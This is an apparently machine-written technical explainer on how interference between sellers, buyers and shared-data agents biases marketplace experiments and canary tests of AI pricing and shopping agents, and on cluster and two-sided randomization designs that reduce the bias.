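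Harm is harder to detect when rivals copy the agent's prices. Suppose an agent raises the price of a $40 kettle to $44, and other sellers use simple rules that copy the increase within a week. On the first day, buyers pay $4 more at sellers with the agent than at sellers without it. A week later, every buyer pays $4 more than before, so the difference between the two groups is zero. A longer experiment would report a smaller average effect than a short one, even though the harm had spread.

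Copied prices can also weaken the platform's limit of three times the 30-day median price, because the limit rises with the median when other sellers follow the agent. The platform can prevent this by calculating the limit from prices before the release and adjusting it for cost changes that the agent didn't cause.

### Demiroglu's simulation of firms that learn

Nobody can observe the same week in a real market both with and without a full rollout, so Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated a market in which both outcomes could be calculated. Firms repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Each firm learned by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the profit from each of 21 output levels and usually choosing the level with the highest estimated profit.

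After 2,500 periods, some of the firms began receiving a subsidy of 5 for each unit they produced, when a unit cost about 20 to make. The subsidy gave those firms a reason to produce more. Their extra output lowered the price for everyone, and all the firms then adjusted their output again. Demiroglu measured average profit over the last 500 of 20,000 periods. Demiroglu also simulated each market with no subsidy, with a subsidy for all firms, and with one firm's subsidy switched on or off, using the same random draws each time.

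The table shows the effects on profit when half the firms received the subsidy at random.

| Quantity | Four firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 124.6 | 88.4 |
| Total effect on subsidized firms | 101.5 | 59.8 |
| Spillover on unsubsidized firms | −50.0 | −39.7 |
| Total effect minus spillover | 151.5 | 99.5 |
| Full-rollout effect | 45.6 | 19.2 |

With four firms, comparisons within a market gave an estimate of about 151.5, the sum of the subsidized firms' gain of 101.5 and the other firms' loss of 50.0. That is more than three times the full-rollout effect. With eight firms, the estimate is more than five times the full-rollout effect.

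Demiroglu tried five statistical methods, including two that use machine learning to adjust for differences between firms, and all five came within about 1% of the same wrong answer. The methods could correct for differences in costs or past profits, but they couldn't estimate what happens when the treated share changes, because that share was the same in every market.

The linear model reproduces these figures closely. With four firms, γ is the full-rollout effect minus the direct effect, or 45.6 − 124.6 = −79.0. The formula for small markets then predicts a difference in means of 124.6 + 79.0/3 = 150.9, compared with 151.5 in the simulation. For eight firms it predicts 98.3, compared with 99.5. Demiroglu suggests the same explanation, that a subsidized firm has one fewer subsidized rival, but does not test it.

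Varying the share of firms that received the subsidy across markets, from 25% to 50% or 75%, helped because the two machine-learning methods could then take that share into account. Their estimates of the full-rollout effect ranged from 3% below to 9% above the true value in markets of four to eight firms. With 12 firms, the estimates were 23% to 33% too low, although many of those firms had not settled on a stable output by the end.

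Random assignment still matters in such a market. With four firms, the simple difference in means exceeded the direct effect by 20% under random assignment, and by 85% when a firm's costs and earlier profits strongly influenced whether it received the subsidy. A platform that lets sellers volunteer for a pricing agent would add this kind of error to the one caused by spillovers.

The exact sizes are specific to one invented market. Its firms earned 1.2 to 1.8 times the profit that standard theory predicts for such competition, and they could not plan ahead or remember what rivals had done. Language-model agents can do both, so they could react more strongly or differently to a rival's agent.

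### A ranking slot gained is a slot lost

Only one listing can be first on a page of search results, and *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes how this inflates the effect measured in an experiment that randomizes listings. A shopper who books one listing doesn't book the others on the page, and most bookings go to listings near the top, where treated and control listings compete for attention.

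Suppose two sellers offer the same kind of lamp. The listing ranked first gets 60 orders a day, and the one ranked second gets 40. Without agents, each seller ranks first half the time and averages 50 orders. In an experiment, one seller gets an agent whose false product claims keep its listing first, and 2% of its orders end in a refund. That seller now has 60 orders and 1.2 refunds a day. If both sellers used the agent, each would again average 50 orders, with 1.0 refund. The experiment therefore overstates refunds per seller by 20%. It also shows the seller with the agent 20 orders ahead, although a full rollout would bring neither seller any extra orders.

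The honest seller does lose 10 orders during the experiment. After a full rollout, both sellers are back at 50 orders, so the loss disappears from the sales figures, but buyers now read false claims on both listings. A platform that tracked only lost sales would conclude that the problem had gone away.

Changing the ranking algorithm creates a similar problem. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) gives an example with four items, two worth 1 to users and two worth 0.9. The old algorithm puts one of the weaker items first, and the new one moves both of the better items to the top. If the experiment assigns some items to each algorithm, the two algorithms can rank different items first. An existing method that breaks such ties at random gave biased results both when 90% of the traffic went to the old algorithm and when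 the traffic was split equally.

One remedy is to rank every listing under both algorithms, then place each listing according to its rank under its own group's algorithm. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) proves that this gives an unbiased comparison of ranking algorithms if there are no feedback loops. An advertising system that holds back sellers who have used much of their budget would create such a loop, because today's ranking would affect how much sellers spend, and therefore tomorrow's ranking.

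The platform can also randomize a ranking agent across buyers. Each buyer then sees a page produced entirely by one version, so listings from the two groups don't compete for places on it. But the buyers still draw on the same stock, and their clicks may train both versions.

### Two agents that learn from the same data

Companies often retrain the old and new versions of an algorithm on the same pool of data. Suppose the new pricing agent tries a higher price for kettles and buyers still pay it. Those sales enter the pool, the old agent trains on them overnight, and the next day both agents charge more. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a recommendation system showed one group of users more recently published content. Users in the control group also began to consume more of it, although nobody had changed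 their algorithm.

Bidding agents have a further problem, because they learn only from winning bids. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn et al., 2026) studies advertising auctions in which the system records a click, or the lack of one, only after its bid wins and the ad appears. A new bidding model trained on records shared with the old model therefore learns from ads it might not have chosen, in auctions it might have lost. Training each model only on its own records avoids this but leaves both with less data, which hurts most when the canary is small. *BAFF* instead discards the old model's records where the two models disagree strongly about the ad or the bid. In a live test, versions trained this way stayed closer to an undisturbed reference model than versions trained on all the records or only on their own.

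Shared data can make the worse algorithm win the comparison. Li and colleagues studied algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. Such an algorithm has to explore, by trying options that may be bad, and exploit, by choosing the option that has done best so far. The researchers measured regret, the total reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option.

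A purchasing agent might choose between supplier A, which satisfies the buyer 80% of the time, and supplier B, which does so 20% of the time. A greedy agent tries each supplier once and then always picks the one with the better average. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that A fails on its first order and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, while B's can never fall to 0 because it includes one success, so the agent stays with B forever. It then loses an average of 0.6 satisfied orders per purchase. Across all cases, the average loss is at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per purchase, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of orders T.

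A well-designed agent that occasionally tries the other supplier avoids this problem. It needs fewer trials as evidence accumulates, so its regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T. After enough orders, its regret is far lower than the greedy agent's.

If the two agents share their data, the exploring agent keeps testing both suppliers and A's true quality becomes clear to both agents. The greedy agent switches to A without running any of the tests itself. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy agent's regret then stays below a fixed limit however large T becomes, while the exploring agent's regret continues to grow. The experiment therefore ranks the greedy agent first. If the company releases it to everyone, nobody explores and the large losses return.

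Whether the comparison favors the better algorithm depends on why the other is worse. If the worse algorithm explores too little, shared data make up for this and it appears better. If it explores too much, it still appears worse, because its own unnecessary trials lower its results. The proofs cover several standard algorithms over long periods. In simulations with two options and 100 rounds, the greedy algorithm also did worse than the other algorithm when each ran alone, but better when they shared data. The comparison still favored the better algorithm in another simulation, where the algorithms differed in the accuracy of their initial beliefs.

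A canary test especially overstates the performance of an agent that explores too little. When 1% of sellers use the new agent, about 99% of the shared data come from the old one, so the new agent gets nearly all the benefit of the old agent's exploration. That benefit shrinks as the new agent replaces the old one, so a gradual ramp can sometimes reveal the problem.

### When the ordinary test is good enough

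A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms are often better off using the ordinary test than correcting for interference. They considered a market with a limited number of identical listings, where the platform randomizes customers and records whether each one books. In the ordinary test, the platform divides the difference in means by its usual standard error and concludes that there is an effect if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Without interference, this test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

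Their main result applies to sign-consistent changes, which either never lower the probability of booking at any level of available stock or never raise it at any level. A confusing extra step at checkout is a plausible example, since it discourages buyers whether 3 units are left or 300.

The false-alarm rate holds because a sign-consistent change can have a full-rollout effect of zero only if it leaves customers' chance of booking the same at every stock level. If it made them more likely to book at some stock levels without making them less likely to book at others, total bookings would rise. So when the full-rollout effect is zero, the treated and control versions behave identically, and the experiment is comparing two random groups of customers who were treated the same way.

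Customers in such an experiment still affect each other through the stock, which might seem to invalidate the standard error. But a shortage lowers bookings in both groups, and most of its influence cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Suppose the individual outcomes have variance V and the average covariance between two customers is C. With N₁ treated and N₀ control customers, the variance of the difference in means is

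(1/N₁ + 1/N₀)(V − C).

Johari and colleagues proved that the ordinary variance formula has exactly this expected value when the two versions are identical, whatever the pattern of dependence between customers.

The ordinary test also detects real effects more often, partly because of its bias. When a sign-consistent change has an effect, the difference in means exaggerates it, which makes it easier to distinguish from chance. A corrected estimate lacks that advantage and is also much noisier. To be unbiased, it must account for how customers would behave at the stock levels typical of a market where everyone has the change and of one where nobody does. During the experiment, stock stays between the two, and in a large market it almost never reaches either. Because there are so few observations to use, the variance of any unbiased estimate grows exponentially with the number of listings. In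 a simulation with 200 listings and a true effect of 2.2 percentage points, the ordinary test missed the effect less often than the best possible unbiased one.

The guarantees fail when a change raises bookings at some stock levels and lowers them at others. Johari and colleagues constructed two extreme examples. In both, control customers book half the time whenever a listing is available. Treated customers book more often than that when at most one listing is taken, but much less often when two or more are taken.

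| | False alarm | Missed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of listings | 100 | 30 |
| Treated booking rate, at most one listing taken | about 60% | 62% |
| Treated booking rate, more listings taken | 10% | 7.45% |
| Full-rollout effect on the booking rate | 0 | +0.0087 |
| Expected difference in means | −0.009 | −0.000007 |

In the first example, the ordinary test will almost certainly show an effect if the sample is large enough, although a full rollout would change nothing. In the second, a full rollout would have an effect, but the test has little chance of detecting it even with 100,000 customers. This is because the direct effects at different stock levels cancel out under the mix of stock levels during the experiment, but not under the mixes with and without a full rollout.

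Some agent harms meet the condition. A shopping agent that adds an unexpected fee or often fails to complete a payment reduces purchases whether stock is plentiful or scarce. For these harms, the platform can run the ordinary test on completed orders without a correction. The test will tend to overestimate the loss, so a guardrail based on the estimate will sometimes block an agent whose real effect is within the margin.

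A pricing agent is much less likely to qualify. Many lower prices when stock is plentiful, which makes buyers more likely to purchase, and raise them when it is scarce, which makes buyers less likely to purchase. Even if an agent raises every price, and so reduces bookings at every stock level, the comparison can give the wrong sign for its effect on profit, as in the example with $10 products.

The result from Johari and colleagues does not cover harm to outsiders, because its proofs concern bookings. If a pricing agent sells out cheap kettles and later buyers overpay elsewhere, the relevant outcome is the price those buyers paid. The proofs also assume that the platform randomizes customers rather than sellers, though Johari and colleagues expect similar results for experiments on listings.

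A platform that randomizes customers can check the condition while the canary runs by recording how much stock is available when each customer arrives and comparing treated and control customers at each stock level. Both groups face the same stock in each comparison, so the results show the direction of the direct effect at that level. In the example of the missed effect, this would show a gain of 12 percentage points when at most one listing was taken and a loss of about 43 points otherwise. Completed orders are frequent enough for this breakdown, but serious harms are too rare, at about one a day in a canary with 10,000 orders.

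## How large the distortion has been when measured

A company can't directly measure an ordinary experiment's error in a real market, but it can test the same change with two designs at once, one less exposed to interference, and compare the results. A few companies have done this, and researchers have used simulations to estimate the error in other markets. The findings range from an overstatement of about a quarter to an error at least nine times the true effect.

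### Randomizing the experimental design

In a meta-experiment, a company randomly assigns an experimental design to each part of its market. It first sorts sellers into clusters of close competitors. In some clusters it assigns the change seller by seller, so treated and control sellers compete for the same buyers. In the others it uses a cluster design, treating either every seller in a cluster or none. Most of a seller's rivals then have the same version it does, much as they would if everyone or no one had the change.

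Both designs estimate the same effect. The company assigned them to clusters at random and ran them in the same week, so interference is a better explanation for a large gap between the estimates than the season or the type of seller.

The linear model shows what the gap measures. Suppose a fraction q of the spillover on each seller comes from rivals in the same cluster. Randomizing seller by seller gives an estimate of β, the direct effect, as before. In the cluster design, a treated seller experiences both β and the spillover qγ from its own cluster, while a control seller experiences neither. Spillovers from other clusters reach both sellers equally and cancel. The cluster design therefore estimates

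β + qγ,

while the full-rollout effect is β + γ. The gap between the two designs is qγ, which equals the whole error only if sellers never compete with anyone outside their own cluster (q = 1).

### Airbnb's fee experiment

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a meta-experiment that Airbnb ran on 2,602,782 listings from March 16 to 21, 2019. The design closely followed one used by Saveski and colleagues at LinkedIn. Airbnb changed the fee that guests pay on top of the host's price, raising it for treated listings and lowering it for control listings. Guests could see the difference because search results showed a total price that included the fee.

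Airbnb built the clusters by grouping up to 1,000 listings that people tended to view in the same search session. It randomized listings individually in a quarter of the clusters and assigned all the listings in a cluster together in the rest.

| | Listing by listing | Whole clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Effect on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

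The two estimates differ by 0.068 bookings per listing. Holtz and colleagues concluded that interference accounted for 19.76% of the ordinary test's estimate, with a 95% margin of error of 9.06 percentage points. Compared with the cluster estimate, the ordinary test overstated the loss of bookings by about 25%. Holtz and colleagues multiplied all the booking figures by a random constant, so the figures are meaningful only relative to each other.

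They attribute the distortion to guests who saw both kinds of listing and moved from those with higher fees to those with lower fees, which added bookings to the control group. Hosts probably contributed little by reacting to each other, since only 21.3% of them looked at even one competing listing in their area in the month before the experiment.

The 19.76% is a lower bound because guests also compare listings from different clusters. In the linear model, β is −0.345 and qγ is 0.068. If the clusters captured all the competition, the full-rollout effect would be −0.277. If they captured only half, γ would be 0.136 and the full-rollout effect would be −0.209, so the ordinary test would have overstated it by 65%.

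This reasoning also requires the change to affect all treated listings in the same direction. Holtz and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, clustering never increases the bias if all the direct effects have the same sign and all the spillovers have the same sign. A higher fee fits this condition because it makes every treated listing less attractive. A pricing agent that raises some prices and lowers others doesn't fit, and they say algorithmic pricing needs further research.

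The researchers expected more distortion in areas with few guests per listing, where a guest who dislikes one listing's fee can easily book another. Where guests are plentiful, almost every listing gets booked whatever its fee. The estimated distortion was consistent with this prediction, at 28.65% in areas with low demand and 12.05% in areas with high demand, but the margins of error were 14.91 and 11.55 percentage points. Clustering also seemed to remove more bias in areas where people mostly compared listings within one cluster (25.92%, compared with 14.98% elsewhere). Neither difference was statistically significant, so both results are only suggestive.

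Even the main result depended on a fairly strong intervention. An earlier Airbnb meta-experiment with a milder pricing change had too little power to detect interference, despite a sample in the millions.

### Auctions, job applications and hotel searches

Economists had reported larger errors before Airbnb's experiment. In a 2014 study of eBay, Blake and Coey reported that a simple experiment could overstate an effect by up to 100%. Holtz and colleagues credit them with first identifying the problem in online marketplaces. A treated bidder who wins an auction takes the item from another bidder, who may be in the control group. In the linear model, an overstatement of 100% means spillovers would cancel half the direct effect after a full rollout.

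Fradkin (2015), in *Search Frictions and the Design of Online Marketplaces*, found errors of a similar size in a model of Airbnb. Fradkin used the company's internal data to estimate how guests search for listings and how often they book one, accounting for the many requests that hosts reject. According to the model, a personalized ranking algorithm would have increased the matching rate by up to 10%, but an A/B test of a new ranking algorithm could overstate its effect by more than 100% in some cases.

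An experiment can also understate an effect. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* describes a possible eBay test of a ranking algorithm for auctions. The old algorithm puts auctions ending soonest at the top, while the new one also considers the quality of the item. Treated buyers might therefore find a good auction early and start bidding. As the auction nears its end, the old algorithm shows it prominently to control buyers, who are then more likely to buy the item. The experiment counts that sale in the control group, even though the new algorithm helped to create it. Wang gives no figure for the size of this error.

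*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) compares two field tests of the same change on a job marketplace. When the company randomized individual users, applications to jobs with no previous applications rose by 71.8%. When it randomized commuting zones, regions in which people tend to both live and work, they rose by 49.7%. The user-level estimate was therefore about 45% higher. One likely reason is that a job can receive its first application only once, so a treated user who applies first takes that chance away from control users. The commuting-zone estimate had a margin of error of 17.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the user-level estimate, partly because there were relatively few zones. The difference between the estimates was still statistically significant.

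In some markets, this loss of precision causes larger errors than the bias. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* used Expedia data to simulate 20,000 hotel searches, in which a price increase at every hotel reduced bookings by 6.9%. Over 500 simulated experiments, randomizing individual hotels gave an average estimate of −10.3%, an overstatement of 49%. Randomizing about 200 clusters of hotels gave −6.1%, much closer to the true effect. But the standard deviation of the cluster estimates was 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for individual hotels, so a typical experiment came closer to the true effect when it randomized individual hotels. If the cluster estimates followed a normal distribution, about a third of the cluster experiments would show bookings rising after a price increase.

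*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found the same trade-off in a simulation of Airbnb. Cluster randomization reduced the bias by up to 62% but made the estimates much more variable. The paper suggests that companies may want to use this design only when they have strong reasons to expect a large bias or an estimate with the wrong sign. The simulation covered one night of bookings and didn't allow hosts to copy each other's prices.

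Ride-hailing companies can estimate the error another way because an algorithm matches riders with drivers. Suppose 100 riders request a car at once and only 80 drivers are free. A discount that brings in 10 more riders adds no trips, even if riders with the discount get more cars than riders without it. The company can discover this by running its matching algorithm twice, once on the requests it would expect if everyone had the discount and once on those it would expect if nobody did. In a marketplace where buyers choose for themselves, the platform would also have to model those choices.

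### Viewers with a limited amount of time

Simulations of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, produced a far larger error. In *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, Farias, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a feature that lets creators stream in high definition. Douyin can test whether the feature increases the time viewers spend on the app by giving it to only some creators. But viewers have limited time, so extra minutes spent watching a creator with the feature can mean fewer minutes spent watching one without it.

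In one example from Farias and colleagues, a viewer would watch a control video for 15 minutes and a treated video for 20. The viewer always leaves after 30 minutes in total, so the feature can't affect total viewing time. If each video has an even chance of being treated, four kinds of session are equally likely. The table compares the ordinary calculation with their proposed correction.

| First and second video | Treated minus control, own minutes only | Treated minus control, including later minutes |
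|---|---|---|
| Treated, treated | 20 + 10 = 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Treated, control | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Control, treated | −15 + 15 = 0 | −30 + 15 = −15 |
| Control, control | −15 − 15 = −30 | −30 − 15 = −45 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0 |

The ordinary calculation counts only the minutes people spend watching each video. It shows treated videos ahead by 2.5 minutes per session, although nobody spends more time on the app. The correction counts all viewing from the start of each video until the viewer leaves. The first video then counts for 30 minutes whether or not it is treated, and the apparent gain disappears.

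In realistic simulations of Douyin's system, the ordinary test's error was at least nine times the true effect. A ratio this high is possible when the true effect is small and the experiment mostly measures time moving from one creator to another. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 99% compared with the best existing alternative.

A marketplace could adapt this idea by linking each order to what happens to later buyers of the same product. If a pricing agent sells all the cheap kettles in the morning, the $150 sales in the afternoon would then be counted with its orders. But the correction assumes that the change doesn't affect which videos people see, and a pricing agent does affect which sellers get orders, so the platform would have to adjust the method before relying on it.

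*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes a more direct check on another video platform. The researchers randomly divided viewers and creators into three equal groups, and viewers could see only videos from creators in their own group. In the first group, half the creators got a new recommendation algorithm, as in an ordinary experiment. The second group used only the new algorithm, and the third used only the old one. Comparing the last two groups gives an interference-free benchmark for judging the ordinary experiment. The researchers consider this design impractical for routine use. In a marketplace, it would also hide two thirds of the stock from every buyer.

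### The US short-selling pilot

Regulators have encountered the same problem. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. For decades, US rules restricted short sales when a share's price was falling. In May 2005, under Regulation SHO, adopted in 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended these restrictions for about 1,000 stocks and kept them for other stocks as a control. In July 2007 it removed them for all stocks.

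Traders often buy and sell many stocks together, so a rule for one stock can affect trading in another. The economists Boehmer, Jones and Zhang later found that the pilot's rule change also affected stocks whose rules had not changed. Control stocks were therefore an imperfect guide to how the market would have behaved without the pilot.

The final step in July 2007 offered another way to look for spillovers. The Commission extended the exemption to all stocks, but the rules for the pilot stocks didn't change because they had been exempt since 2005. A sudden change in short selling of the pilot stocks could therefore be a spillover from the others. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the credit crisis that was beginning that summer.

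### From bookings to serious harm

Suppose a pricing agent would cause 100 extra serious harms a day after a full rollout in the marketplace with 20,000 sellers. The table shows how many the platform would predict from its canary if interference distorted the harm rate as much as it distorted the outcomes in the studies above. The Douyin row assumes that the canary overstates the harm, as in the example with the 30-minute limit.

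| Market and outcome | Evidence | Overstatement | Predicted extra harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, bookings after a fee change | Field experiment | At least 25% | At least 125 |
| Job marketplace, first applications | Field experiments | About 45% | About 145 |
| Expedia, bookings after a price increase | Simulation | 49% | 149 |
| Airbnb, effect of a ranking algorithm | Estimated model | Over 100% in some cases | Over 200 |
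| Douyin, viewing time | Simulation | At least 900% | At least 1,000 |

If harm followed this pattern, the platform would sometimes block an acceptable agent but would be unlikely to release a dangerous one. The pattern is far from certain, though. When Airbnb raised the fee on one listing, competing listings gained bookings, which partly offset the direct effect. If rivals copy a pricing agent's high prices, the spillover instead adds to the direct effect, and the canary understates the harm. The field experiments in the table measured sales and applications in markets where one participant's gain was often another's loss, so a platform can't assume that its canary overstates harm by a similar percentage.

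None of these experiments involved autonomous agents. Airbnb's hosts had six days to respond to a fee change, and most had not looked at a competing listing in the previous month. A pricing agent can check its rivals' prices every few minutes, so copied prices could spread within hours.

In Anthropic's office market, sellers with the stronger agent received lower prices on average when the buyer had it too. This is consistent with sellers losing part of their advantage as the better agent spreads, but the items in the two groups of sales may have differed.

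A platform could run its own meta-experiment on serious harm, but it would have to expose many buyers to the agent. Suppose it uses each design for half of its 20,000 sellers and gives the agent to half the sellers in each part. If the ordinary design estimates 1.25 extra serious harms per 10,000 orders and the cluster design correctly estimates 1, interference accounts for 20% of the ordinary estimate, about the same as at Airbnb. Even if each harm occurred independently, the platform would need about 30 days for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the agent would cause about 1,500 extra serious harms in that time. The platform could measure the distortion in average prices much sooner because every order has a price, but the distortion in serious harm could be larger or have the opposite sign.

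## Randomizing clusters or both sides of the market

A platform can reduce the distortion in its harm rate by changing what it randomizes, even if it can't measure that distortion. It can assign clusters of competing sellers together, as Airbnb did. It can also assign buyers and sellers separately, which shows how the agent affects trades it takes no part in. Both make the estimates noisier, and some agents aren't suited to either approach.

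### Building clusters of competitors

The platform first needs a measure of which sellers compete. Airbnb used search sessions, because two listings compete for a guest only if the guest considers both. Holtz and colleagues describe how the company got from those sessions to its clusters and its estimate:

1. Record the sequence of listings that each person viewed in a search session.
2. Train a model to predict which listings appear near a given listing in these sequences. The model represents each listing by 16 numbers, called an embedding, and listings that people view in similar sessions get similar numbers.
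3. Put all listings in one cluster, split it in two according to the embeddings, and keep splitting the parts. Stop after 20 levels, or when a new part would have fewer than 20 listings.
4. Choose a maximum size and cut the tree of clusters there. Airbnb chose 1,000 listings.
5. Give each cluster an even chance of treatment, and assign all its listings together.
6. Compare clusters that had similar bookings and revenue before the experiment, and calculate the standard error by cluster.

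The experiment had 5,960 such clusters, with an average of 328 listings each. To compare possible sets of clusters, Holtz and colleagues add up the interference that crosses cluster boundaries:

Q = |Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × 1(i and j are in different clusters)|.

Here Bᵢⱼ is the effect on listing i of treating listing j, and the last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A lower Q means better clusters. Nobody can observe B directly, so the researchers instead used how often people viewed two listings in the same session.

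Obvious groupings, such as product categories, can put close competitors in different clusters. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (Jain and Appala, 2024) describes a test of a new Amazon algorithm that bids for ads on external search engines. A search for "Harry Potter" can bring up a book, a toy and a blanket, all competing for the same click. Jain and Appala therefore linked products whose ads appeared for the same search, giving less weight to searches that brought up many different products.

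The company then divided more than 200 million products into 10,000 clusters of similar size. About 36% of the total link weight still ran between clusters. Fewer clusters would have reduced that share but left fewer units to randomize. An earlier test that randomized single products had estimated a gain of about 44%, but the actual gain was about 24%. The cluster test found a rise in the click rate consistent with the rise after the full release.

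Geography can replace browsing data for defining clusters when trade is local, as with restaurant meals or used furniture. It is of little use for goods that sellers ship anywhere, such as kettles.

### Measuring harm to sellers when buyers have the agent

A company that wants to know whether a shopping agent harms sellers might give the agent to half of all buyers, chosen individually. About half of every seller's customers would then have the agent, so comparing sellers would show no effect, however much harm the agent did.

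LinkedIn faces this problem when it changes what viewers see and wants to measure the effect on the people who create posts. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes the company's solution, which is to randomly divide creators into two groups and give each viewer the version assigned to the group whose posts they see more often. The change is not applied to the creators themselves. The loss rate is the share of a creator's audience, weighted by past contact, that gets the version assigned to the other group.

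The initial loss rate was 30.0%. Discarding every creator with a loss rate above 20% removed 85% of creators but reduced the overall rate only to 28.7%, because the discarded creators' viewers still saw posts from both groups. LinkedIn instead removed the worst creators in small batches and reassigned all viewers after each batch. Five rounds reduced the loss rate to 17.5% and kept 83% of creators.

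For job postings, employers in the same industry attract many of the same applicants, so LinkedIn first grouped those employers and assigned each group together. This further reduced the loss rate, from 15.25% to 6.65%, but it rose to 8.45% after 14 days as people's habits changed. In a real experiment with a different selection of users and period of data, the initial rate was about 16%.

A marketplace could use the same method to test whether buyers' agents deceive sellers. But LinkedIn's method removes the creators with the largest audiences at the start, because they have viewers in both groups. A marketplace that did the same would exclude its largest sellers, who may handle much of the trade. Su and Yan reweight the remaining creators to resemble the full population, but reweighting can't show how an agent treats a kind of seller that is missing altogether.

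### How much leaks out of a cluster

When a fraction q of the spillover on each seller comes from its own cluster, the cluster design estimates β + qγ and the full-rollout effect is β + γ. The remaining bias is therefore

(β + qγ) − (β + γ) = −(1 − q)γ.

If 70% of competition stays within clusters, the bias is 30% of the spillover, with the opposite sign. If 90% stays within clusters, the bias falls to 10% of the spillover. The table applies this to the four pricing agents introduced earlier. At full rollout, each agent would add 1 serious harm per 10,000 orders, or 100 a day.

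| Case | β | γ | Seller by seller | Clusters, q = 0.7 | Clusters, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | +2 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Equal signs | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Spillover only | 0 | +1 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Direct benefit, harmful spillover | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

With a margin of 0.5 and enough data, three of these four agents would pass a seller-by-seller test, but all four would fail a cluster test with q = 0.7. The agent in the last row would pass the cluster test if q fell below two thirds.

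Su and Yan correct for the remaining leakage by scaling up the estimate. Suppose 20% of each group's audience has the wrong version. Treated creators then have an audience that is 80% treated, and control creators have one that is 20% treated. The comparison captures only 60 percentage points of the change from no treated viewers to all treated viewers, so the estimate must be divided by 0.6, which makes it about 1.67 times as large. This assumes that each additional treated viewer has the same effect.

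The correction works for LinkedIn because the creators have no direct effect of their own. It can make matters worse when the sellers themselves have the agent. In the first row of the table, dividing 1.30 by 0.7 gives 1.86, which is further from the true value of 1. The platform should correct only the spillover. If it also has a seller-by-seller estimate, it can calculate

full-rollout effect = seller-by-seller estimate + (cluster estimate − seller-by-seller estimate) / q.

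In the second row, this gives 0.40 + 0.42/0.7 = 1.00. The result depends on a good estimate of q, and dividing by q magnifies any random error in the gap between the two estimates.

### Leaks through the agents themselves

Maps of shared buyers or searches miss some connections that agents create. One firm might run pricing agents for 400 sellers in 80 different clusters. If its new agent saves a note that buyers will pay $44 for a kettle and the old agent reads it, the old agent will raise control sellers' prices too. Retraining both agents on a common pool of sales has the same effect.

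Suppose the agent's only effect is a spillover that causes 1 serious harm per 10,000 orders. If 0.7 of that harm reaches sellers through buyers in their own cluster and 0.3 reaches every seller through a shared model, the cluster design estimates 0.7 harms per 10,000 orders. The platform's map could show that no buyer shops outside a single cluster, which would suggest q = 1, but the estimate would still be zero if all of the harm traveled through the shared model.

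The platform can limit this by running separate copies of the agent for treated and control clusters, with separate memories and training data. The treated copy should still serve all the treated clusters, because sellers would also learn from each other's sales after a full rollout. An outside firm may refuse to split its agent. The platform would then have to put all of that firm's sellers in the same group, which would leave little to randomize if the firm had customers in most clusters.

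A shared agent also makes clusters less independent. If a faulty update causes all 100 treated clusters to overcharge at the same time, they count as evidence of one bad update, not 100 separate failures. A platform that calculated standard errors by cluster would be too confident about how often such updates occur.

Shopping agents can also change which sellers compete. A person might look at five kettles, while an agent can check every kettle on the site. Clusters built from human browsing could become much less useful once buyers receive the agent. The platform can check this during the experiment by measuring from the logs how often agents compare sellers from different clusters.

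### The loss of precision

Sellers in one cluster resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred sellers from across the market. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the sample needed for a given power. For clusters of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sellers in each cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of outcome variance that lies between clusters. The 1 is the variance that a sample of unrelated sellers would have. Each seller also has m − 1 neighbors in its cluster, and each neighbor repeats part of the same information, in proportion to ρ. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering costs nothing. If ρ is 1, all the sellers in a cluster have the same outcome, the design effect is m, and the cluster is worth one seller.

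For clusters of unequal size, a common correction is

1 + [(1 + cv²)m̄ − 1]ρ,

where m̄ is the average cluster size and cv is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by that average. The product (1 + cv²)m̄ is the size of the cluster to which a typical seller belongs, which is larger than the average cluster because big clusters contain more sellers. With m̄ = 100 and ρ = 0.02, equal clusters have a design effect of 2.98. If the standard deviation is also 100, the design effect is 4.98, and 20,000 sellers provide as much information as about 4,000 unrelated ones.

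Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. The standard errors and sample sizes that Holtz and colleagues report imply a design effect of about 2.6. With an average of 328 listings per cluster, this corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.005 if we treat the clusters as equal in size.

An analyst who ignores the clusters will underestimate the standard error. With a design effect of 2.98, the true standard error is 1.73 times the one from the ordinary formula, and a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 26%.

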